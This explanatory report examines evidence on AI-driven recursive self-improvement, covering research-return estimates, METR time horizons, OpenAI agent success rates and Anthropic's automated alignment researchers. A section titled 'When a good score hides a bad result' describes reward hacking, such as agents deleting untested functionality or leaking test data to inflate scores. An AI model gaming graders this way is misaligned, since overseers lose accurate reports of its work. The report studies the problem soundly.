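Here r is the returns to research, a is how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and b is how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient.

The simple argument for a runaway loop assumes that AI does all the research. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers, so a × b equals 1 and only r matters. As long as people and chips still supply much of the research effort, a × b can be much smaller than 1, so a laboratory could have an r well above 1 today without having a self-sustaining loop.

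### Putting numbers into the condition

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho and colleagues found that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Staff numbers and the supply of chips also roughly tripled each year, so their estimate of r is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate b using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across the models in Epoch AI's data, ten times as much training compute is associated with about 15 more points. They assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds the same 15 points, which makes b about 6.5 in their units.

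They found almost no evidence on a, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With r at 1 and b at 6.5, a must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means every additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have needed to get at least 15% more research done just by switching models.

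The real figure was probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not yet shown that AI saved engineers any time. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold uplift. A 4-fold uplift over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

The match is loose because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the 4-fold figure very likely too high. Even if it were right, research effort would have risen by less than 4-fold, since research needs more than labour. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

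They do think the loop is getting stronger. GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4 helped researchers much more than GPT-2's improvements over GPT-1 did, so an average over many models understates what the latest ones contribute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that its researchers found the help worth paying for.

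The conclusion depends heavily on r. Ho has since estimated that algorithms across the whole development process improve 10-fold a year. That would raise r to about 2.1 and cut the required gain to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be self-sustaining at a gain of 9%. But a 10-fold rate doesn't fit the other inputs. At that rate, better algorithms alone would add 15 points a year to Epoch's index, and training compute, which has historically grown 4- to 5-fold a year, would add another 9 or 10. The index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, much closer to what a threefold rate implies.

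Counting the rapid growth in AI-written code pushes the result the other way. If running AI researchers took 10% of a company's research budget and grew at the rate OpenAI reported, total research effort would be growing so fast that r would fall to about 0.6. Each ECI point would then have to add 27%. Cunningham and colleagues left this input out of their estimate because no company has published what share of its spending goes to running AI researchers.

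### Spurts, ceilings and money

A loop can also sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce what they call a growth spurt. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency nearly doubles and then stalls until someone improves the other. Some parts also have little room to improve. A kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

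METR found signs of such a limit in July 2026, when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train quickly. Human work on the problem costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR based the agents' result on a single run on one task, so newer agents or other tasks could give a different result.

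Revenue could make up for some weakness in the software loop. In the full model, the loops that run through revenue and investment add to the core loop, so if the software loop had 56% of the necessary strength, they would need to supply the other 44%. Cunningham and colleagues left these loops out of the calibration because the loops are slower and would require five more elasticities. The loops are also currently hard to measure because AI companies mostly spend investors' money, and investors respond to what they expect models to do as well as to what models can do now.

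### What companies could publish

Much of the uncertainty is about figures that AI companies already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask for research budgets broken down into staff, experiments and the cost of running AI systems as researchers, and for staff numbers that separate researchers from other employees.

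A company could measure *a* directly by giving a more capable model to a random half of its research teams and comparing how much each half achieves. It could estimate how easily labour can replace compute by surveying its research managers, which would be much cheaper than giving teams randomised amounts of each. The survey would ask how much more progress the managers would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from the people who decide how to divide the budget.

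### Returns to research after full automation

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for particular kinds of software by comparing past improvements with the research effort behind them. Their best data, from the chess engine Stockfish, gave an r of 0.825. With that r, each doubling of efficiency would take about 16% longer than the last if AI did all the research and the AI researchers worked perfectly in parallel.

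For the other kinds of software, they report 90% intervals:

- computer vision: 0.82 to 2.42
- reinforcement learning, measured by how little practice a system needs: 0.46 to 3.67
- SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once: 1.28 to 6.90
- linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits: 0.25 to 3.10

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. At the top of the interval for computer vision, each doubling would take a third less time than the last, and at the bottom it would take 16% longer. The data are therefore consistent with either a runaway loop or one that gradually slows down.

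Readers have also taken different figures from the survey. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, derives its default r for software, about 1.25, from the survey's results. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho themselves warn that dividing one growth rate by another probably overestimated the returns for computer chess by a wide margin. Cunningham and colleagues use the same shortcut to get an r of 1. If it also overestimates r for language models, the loop needs more than 15% per point.

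Estimates for language models are also inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden treat r as uncertain in their simulations, so their 60% chance of a large explosion already allows for the possibility that returns are too low.

Before full automation, the tasks that only people can do set a separate limit. Karthik Tadepalli's paper for GovAI gives a formula for it:

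maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula applies when σ is below 1 and compute is unlimited. If σ were 0.5 and AI could do half the tasks, research capacity could rise at most 4-fold. With the same σ, the limit would be 100-fold if AI could do 90% of the tasks.

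The formula gives a rough test of reported uplift. For research capacity to rise 10-fold, AI would need to be able to do at least 68% of research tasks if σ is 0.5, or 90% if one task can't replace another at all. A company whose AI could do only a third of the tasks should therefore be unable to reach a 10-fold rise, however many copies it ran, unless other tasks can easily make up for the ones that still need people.

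### How far labour can replace chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, use price changes to try to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more compute per researcher. If it needs both in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change.

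In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. In the alternative model, the elasticity of substitution between them is about zero, so extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

The two models give different results because they define the compute input differently. The baseline counts all research compute. The alternative allows for the growing size of frontier models, which makes each realistic experiment more expensive. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity then appears to be 2. But if a realistic experiment now also needs four times as much compute, its price relative to wages has doubled. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher, so the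 elasticity is zero.

Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. We can't tell from companies' purchases alone, because companies may run large experiments out of necessity or because they can afford to. Whitfill and Wu also had to construct their own measures of wages and research compute from limited data. They call their result a first estimate and plan randomised trials to get a better one.

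### Naam's shortfall

Ramez Naam reached the most pessimistic conclusion. In September 2026, he estimated that the software loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to improve very quickly, and stresses that better data could change his answer.

Cunningham's threshold for a self-sustaining loop is 15% more research effort per ECI point. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, each point adds about 1.5% to 3%. Research effort would then have grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The table gives the same calculation for several measures of what AI contributes.

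| Measure of AI's contribution | Gain | Gain per ECI point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, spring 2026 | 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 |
| METR's survey, highest estimate of value | 2-fold | 4% | 3.6 |
| Experiments per researcher at OpenAI | 1.6-fold | 3% | 5.2 |
| METR's survey, lowest estimate of value | 1.4-fold | 2% | 7.3 |

The figures come from different companies and periods, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it shows that Naam and Cunningham could agree on the whole model and still reach very different shortfalls if one relied on researchers' estimates of their own speed and the other counted finished work.

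Naam prefers to count finished work, and points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, each doubling of tokens raises the number of experiments by about 7%.

This is good evidence that AI activity is a poor measure of research, but weaker evidence about whether the loop can sustain itself. If OpenAI's chips were already fully used, help with coding could not have produced many more experiments. Researchers might also have used AI to choose better experiments or analyse them more thoroughly, and a count of experiments would miss both. But if a shortage of chips did limit the number of experiments, that supports the economists' view that labour can't easily replace compute.

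Naam also questions what a growing population of AI researchers would achieve. He notes that Eth and Davidson assume in their illustrative model that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and that Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. But in the experiments Naam reviews on large groups of agents, each tenfold increase in agents adds at best the same fixed amount to their ability to solve hard problems. Such gains can't sustain a runaway loop if each doubling of efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last.

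Those experiments mostly tested whether more agents could solve a harder problem. But much AI research consists of trying many separate ideas, and Naam accepts that the amount of independent work done can grow in proportion to the number of agents. His objection is therefore strongest if further progress depends on conceptual breakthroughs, as he thinks, and weaker if Favaro and Clark are right that most progress comes from fixing one problem after another.

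### The estimates compared

| Source | Parameter | Value | Data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Research effort gained per ECI point | About 9% at most; 15% needed | Staff survey, ECI scores, growth in staff, chips and efficiency | Not self-sustaining, but strengthening |
| Naam | Strength of the software loop | A tenth to a fifth of what it needs | Includes OpenAI's data on its own research | Far from self-sustaining |
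| *Estimating Idea Production* | r for computer chess | 0.825 | Stockfish | Slows down even after full automation |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | r for four other kinds of software | 0.25 to 6.90 across all four intervals | Past software progress | Above 1 for SAT solvers; otherwise undecided |
| *GATE* | r for software | 1.25 | Its reading of *Estimating Idea Production* | Speeds up after full automation |
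| *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* | r for three areas of AI | Ranges on both sides of 1 | Past software progress | Undecided |
| *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, baseline | Elasticity between labour and compute | Strong substitutes | Wages, compute prices and purchases | Compute need not stop an explosion |
| The same paper, allowing for larger experiments | Elasticity between labour and compute | About 0 | The same | Compute stops it |
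| Davidson and Houlden | Chance of fitting three years of progress into one | About 60% | Simulations with uncertain inputs | Probably a large burst after full automation |
| GovAI | Share of simulations with an explosion | 49% | Simulations | Undecided |

Some of these results only seem to conflict. Cunningham and Naam ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while the estimates of r concern what would happen once AI did all the research. The loop could be far too weak to sustain itself today and still accelerate on its own after full automation, or it could strengthen until AI does every task and then slow down.

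### Why better methods have not settled it

The real disagreements come mostly from a lack of data. Only a handful of companies have been training frontier models, and only for a few years, so one company's unusual year of hiring can noticeably change an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, cite staff growth of 2- to 3-fold a year. If total research effort doubled each year instead of tripling, r would be about 1.6 instead of 1.

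Nobody outside the companies can observe research effort directly, either. Total staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers, and published figures for compute rarely separate experiments from other uses. When researchers overestimate the growth in effort, they underestimate r, and vice versa.

Software progress may depend on growing compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small models. Some methods evidently improve efficiency only in large training runs. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, such improvements would eventually stop helping.

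Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If training compute is fixed at 100, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Past data from a period of growing compute would therefore make software look like a powerful source of progress, but the software loop would still stall as soon as compute stopped growing.

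They also offer the more hopeful explanation that companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do. The historical data can't show how many such methods exist, because the leading companies have had little reason to look for them.

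### What the November measurements change

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't by itself contradict Cunningham's verdict. A loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies any progress that comes from more chips and people. A loop with 56% of the necessary strength adds a further 56% of each gain, then 56% of that, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. In the long run, such a loop could more than double the rate at which methods improve, but progress would stop accelerating once the amplification had taken full effect.

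METR's result is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate. A loop with a tenth to a fifth of the strength needed to sustain itself would make methods improve only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, while METR's figures imply that AI alone makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to Smith, one of Naam's four main arguments is that there is no sign of acceleration. METR's finding challenges that argument too, at least for Anthropic.

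Spending could explain part of the gap. If a company runs 100 times as many AI researchers because its budget has grown, research speeds up even if each new model is hardly better than the last. AI would then be accelerating research without a strong loop, and the acceleration would fade if spending levelled off. Garicano and Imas's finding that each unit of progress costs more fits this explanation.

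*Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics think Anthropic's gains came from compute spending that was growing even faster. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, and Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might explain why the acceleration began but not how long it has lasted. It remains unclear how much Anthropic gained from better models and how much from running more of them.

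The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October doesn't raise the return in Cunningham's calculation above the threshold either. A 12-fold gain works out to at least 15% per point only if the index rose by no more than about 16 points after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 had already gained that much, and Anthropic's best internal model in October was almost certainly well ahead of it, so the average return since February 2025 still appears too low.

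The return on the most recent points might be higher, and it matters more for what happens next. Staff estimates tripled between Mythos Preview and the best model in October, which would meet the threshold if the October model scored no more than about 7 points higher. At Anthropic's old pace of about 15 points a year on its own index, scores would rise nearly 8 points in six months, slightly too many to meet the threshold. At the new pace, they would rise about 14 points, and the return would be only around 8% per point. These figures mix two indices and depend on informal polls, so they can't rule out that the loop has recently crossed the threshold.

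Forecasters have reacted more strongly than the people who built these models. Besides the AI Futures Project and Patel, *Quickly, There's No Time* names the AI researcher Paul Christiano among those who made new predictions after METR's report. Smith's account of the debate, written after that report, repeats Naam's September argument and mentions no revision. Naam has said he wants to recalibrate as new evidence arrives, and he has made predictions about data that Anthropic recently released. Anthropic could make the recalculation much more reliable by publishing the October model's ECI score and the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI researchers.

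## How reliably AI does research on its own

A laboratory can speed up its research with AI agents that often fail, as long as people notice the failures. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed even though, as Infobae reports, its staff told METR that AI mostly assists them. For full recursive self-improvement, an AI would have to build its successor alone, handling every kind of research work and catching its own mistakes. Most of the evidence for this ability comes from tasks that a computer can score, so much depends on whether success on those tasks carries over to open-ended research and to other fields.

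### OpenAI's record of its agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real research work. For its September report, it grouped the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents by the estimated time a person would need. It used an AI classifier to decide whether the agent succeeded, and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but many successes needed human help.

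In October 2026, AI agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to eight hours, according to OpenAI's November report. Since March, their success rate had risen from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Results vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. The table adds details of the November report, taken from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, while the other rows are specific tasks.

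| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models (inference code) | 25% |

Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. The low figure for inference code doesn't fit that expectation well. Perhaps such code is hard because it has to work within a large existing system, and testing one part may miss a fault that appears only when the whole system runs.

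OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If agents spend half their time monitoring training runs and half writing inference code, the success rates in the table give an average of 52%. If researchers then notice that agents are better at monitoring and assign them three times as much of it as coding, the average rises to about 66%, even though the agents haven't improved. Changes in delegation could also make improvement look smaller, since people who trust a better model may give it harder problems.

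Researchers evidently find the agents worth using despite the failures. The median researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's list prices in mid-August and $2,400 worth by October. For the heaviest-using tenth, it was at least $23,000. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, and more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents working at once during the busiest moments. However, these figures measure how much the agents were used, not how good their work was, and they include work on flawed plans.

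### What the researchers would trade

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

These answers imply only a modest uplift. If a team of ten would be equally happy with six people and agents, each of the six must be doing the work of about 1.7 people. The answer about compute implies an uplift of about 1.4, which is enough to make up for losing 30% of the chips under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights. Both figures are far below the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the same month, and close to the gains in value that METR found in its May survey.

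The comparison is rough because the calculation assumes that the alternative was to have no agents at all, and because people may hesitate to trade away colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. Infobae reports a more enthusiastic result from another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024.

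The same report describes who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea and models only with helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the stages after pretraining) and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

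Agents had also done little to decide what research to pursue. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share in August. Its researchers complain that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", poor work that someone has to review closely before trying it at full scale. If people still choose the problems and reject the bad answers, the whole team achieves more than a 46% success rate suggests, but the agents are further from working without people than that rate implies.

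### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard to automate partly because one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent can't repair an error, the chance of finishing correctly is p multiplied by itself n times:

chance of success = pⁿ

| Chance that each step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
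| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would fail nearly two-thirds of the time on a 100-step project. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore have a large effect. Going from 99% to 99.9% lets the agent handle projects about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The required reliability matters just as much. If an agent succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and its chance of a fatal error is the same in every hour of work, it will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 4 hours and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls the 50% threshold in METR's best-known chart a low bar and points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

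Agents do better than the formula predicts if they can test their work. If a test catches nine out of ten errors and the agent fixes them, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%. OpenAI's data suggest that something like this may be happening. Assuming the shorter tasks typically take three hours and the longer ones six, an agent with a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would manage only 21% on the longer ones if errors simply accumulated. OpenAI measured 35%, so length alone doesn't explain why agents fail. Agents may be recovering from mistakes, or researchers may choose long tasks that suit agents.

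### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures how task length affects AI models' success on a fixed set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, had doubled about every seven months for six years. Among more recent models, it has doubled roughly every four months.

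Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023; OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024; and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to tell where its limit was. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%.

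The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR averages the times of people who completed each task and treats the average as exact, although some people failed and some tasks have only an estimated time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

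A reliable trend on artificial tasks may still be a poor guide to real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its benchmark tasks and real work. A computer can score every benchmark task, none involves working with other agents, few require the AI to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong if AI's performance on real work follows a similar trend from a lower starting point, so the data from inside the companies matter a great deal.

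METR has tried to make its tests more realistic. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding.

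### Naam's case for much shorter horizons

Ramez Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares METR's chart with OpenAI's published records and with a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

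Naam then projects the same models' 80% horizons from METR's data, in which each extra 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes with a doubling of the horizon. The projected horizons are 33 times as long as the actual ones for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the actual horizons more than 100-fold. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend predicted.

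METR has long accepted part of this argument. It measures human times with generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. If that were true at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. METR also argued in its original paper that even a tenfold error in the horizons would only delay the forecast, because the trend would soon make up the difference. At one doubling every four months, closing the full 33-fold gap would take about 20 months.

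This reply holds only if horizons grow as fast in real work as on the benchmark, and Naam denies that they do. OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The table is again based on task lengths of three hours for one group and six for the other, with the kind of curve METR uses fitted to each month's rates.

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
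| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. At 80%, it would take a year and a half to double, so Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose. The 80% figures are less certain, because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks used to draw it, although the October figure is close to Naam's own.

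An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If one task in ten is impossible as the researcher described it, agents succeeded at 51% and 39% of the possible tasks in October, compared with 46% and 35% of all tasks, and the 80% horizon rises from 17 to 28 minutes. If more than a fifth of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Naam has tried to allow for this and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

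OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check, according to Newsroom America. The outlet adds that people disagree about what the gap means. An AI that works alone has to meet the higher standard, so Naam's figures are a serious problem for anyone who expects full self-improvement soon. They matter less to a researcher who can run four attempts at once and keep the best, if checking four results takes less time than doing the work.

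### Three tests of research judgement

METR's November update includes tasks that no computer can score reliably. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. That summary may be too harsh, because the outlet also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models' judgement therefore seems to be improving too, from a low starting point. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, since experts have to grade each attempt and may disagree.

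Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

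Since the work was unpublished, the agents had no finished paper to copy, and the people who knew each question best judged the answers. But two case studies can't establish a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different answer. Newer models might also do better. Even so, the agents failed at judging what makes a result worth having, which OpenAI's researchers say is also where their own agents are weakest.

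The most favourable case is Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, Claude agents that worked in April 2026 on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, compared with 23% for two human researchers. If the weak model got 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80%, the humans' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method would bring it to 79.4%.

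The agents worked a combined 800 hours, while two people who each worked a 40-hour week would have had 80. The agents' compute cost about $22.50 an hour. Fast, cheap repetition is an advantage of AI, but it was useful here because people had already found a way to score progress on an open question numerically. The best method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, which the score hadn't measured.

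The two experiments differ in subject, models and scale, so the scoring may not fully explain why their results differ. A fairer test would give the same agents the same question twice, once with a score and once with only a description of what the researchers wanted to learn.

### When a good score hides a bad result

Reward hacking, or raising a score without doing the job better, can be very simple. An agent asked to make a program faster without breaking it can get a high score by deleting half of what the program does, if the tests cover only the other half. An agent asked to raise a model's accuracy can let the test questions leak into the training data. This can happen without anyone intending it, because any search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep whatever exploits a flaw in the scoring.

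Chance can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes to a training program, and random variation typically moves the measured speed by 1%. The best of the 20 will look nearly 2% faster on average. METR ran into this problem when it tested six models on NanoGPT. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be added to the project, but that many weren't very original.

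In ordinary research, a false result wastes the time of whoever builds on it, but an automated loop may start its next round from a false result before anyone has looked at it. Repeating the measurement removes most errors due to chance, but it doesn't help if the test rewards the wrong thing, because the flawed result will pass again.

The same problem distorts measurements of how good the agents are. Suppose agents actually succeed at 40% of tasks and the grader passes one failure in ten. The measured success rate would be 46%. On harder tasks, where agents succeed only 5% of the time, the measured rate would be 14.5%, and about two-thirds of the apparent successes would be false. The figures are therefore least reliable for the hardest tasks. TechRadar notes that work at OpenAI that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix, and an AI classifier could miss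 some of them too.

Training can increase the error, because reinforcement learning also strengthens behaviour that exploits the grader. If the company later measures progress with a similar grader, the success rate may rise partly because newer models are better at producing work that looks right. It helps to have people outside the project grade the work, as in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, but this is slow and expensive, so most published measurements still rely on automatic scores.

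### Would skill at AI research spread to other fields?

Robin Hanson writes on his blog Overcoming Bias that AI companies may be wrong to treat success in mathematics and coding as a sign of general intelligence. He suspects that intelligence consists mostly of separate skills, and he compares the companies' approach to a country's choice of schooling. People who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard subjects well, so it makes sense to pick the best mathematics students for important jobs. But a country that taught its people mainly mathematics would not get rich, because the world needs few mathematicians and the training does little for other professions.

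Hanson expects that even a runaway improvement in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy. His evidence is that AI has made little difference to most other jobs. He adds that even programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, though he would expect it to if AI made them much more productive.

Readers replied that it was too soon to look for such effects. One pointed out that the benefits of coding agents had been obvious to many engineers for only about a year, so managers had not yet completed a full round of annual reviews and hiring plans. Another imagined an AI that tripled the speed of a piece of shared software. The company might still reject the improvement, because colleagues would have to understand and trust the new code before accepting it. These replies explain why wages and productivity are slow to respond, but they don't show that the underlying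 skill is general.

Benchmarks offer some support for a general ability. Naam's rule is that models with higher ECI scores, which reflect a broad mix of tests, tend to have longer time horizons, meaning they can complete longer software tasks. But both measures favour answers that a computer can check, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. The exception among its measures was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, though Epoch AI had too few early results to be sure.

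Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, tried Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the model figured out how to control a small programmable keyboard without public instructions and wrote six games for it. When Mollick asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, the model compared 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which local parks and water projects were coming up. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence but says it still falls well behind people in important areas. The business is a better reply to Hanson than the games, because success in business is harder to check than code. But Mollick judged a plan and some sample issues before customers had decided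 whether the newsletter was worth buying.

Even if Hanson is right about separate skills, progress could also take less time than the decades he predicts if automated engineers build as many practice environments as Dwarkesh Patel expects. At OpenAI, agents working on their own currently succeed at 29% of the tasks that involve building such environments. Most of these environments are for AI research, a subject that the people checking the work know well.

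## Why the loop is treated as a danger, and what companies have promised

Safety researchers worry about self-improving AI largely because checking a model takes time. If models improve faster but checking doesn't speed up, each model will help build the next before anyone understands it well. Some of this danger arises as soon as progress doubles in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, even without a runaway loop. Companies have responded with thresholds, outside evaluators and, since autumn 2026, short delays. Most of these promises are voluntary, and few would force a company to stop.

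### How a faster loop could cause harm

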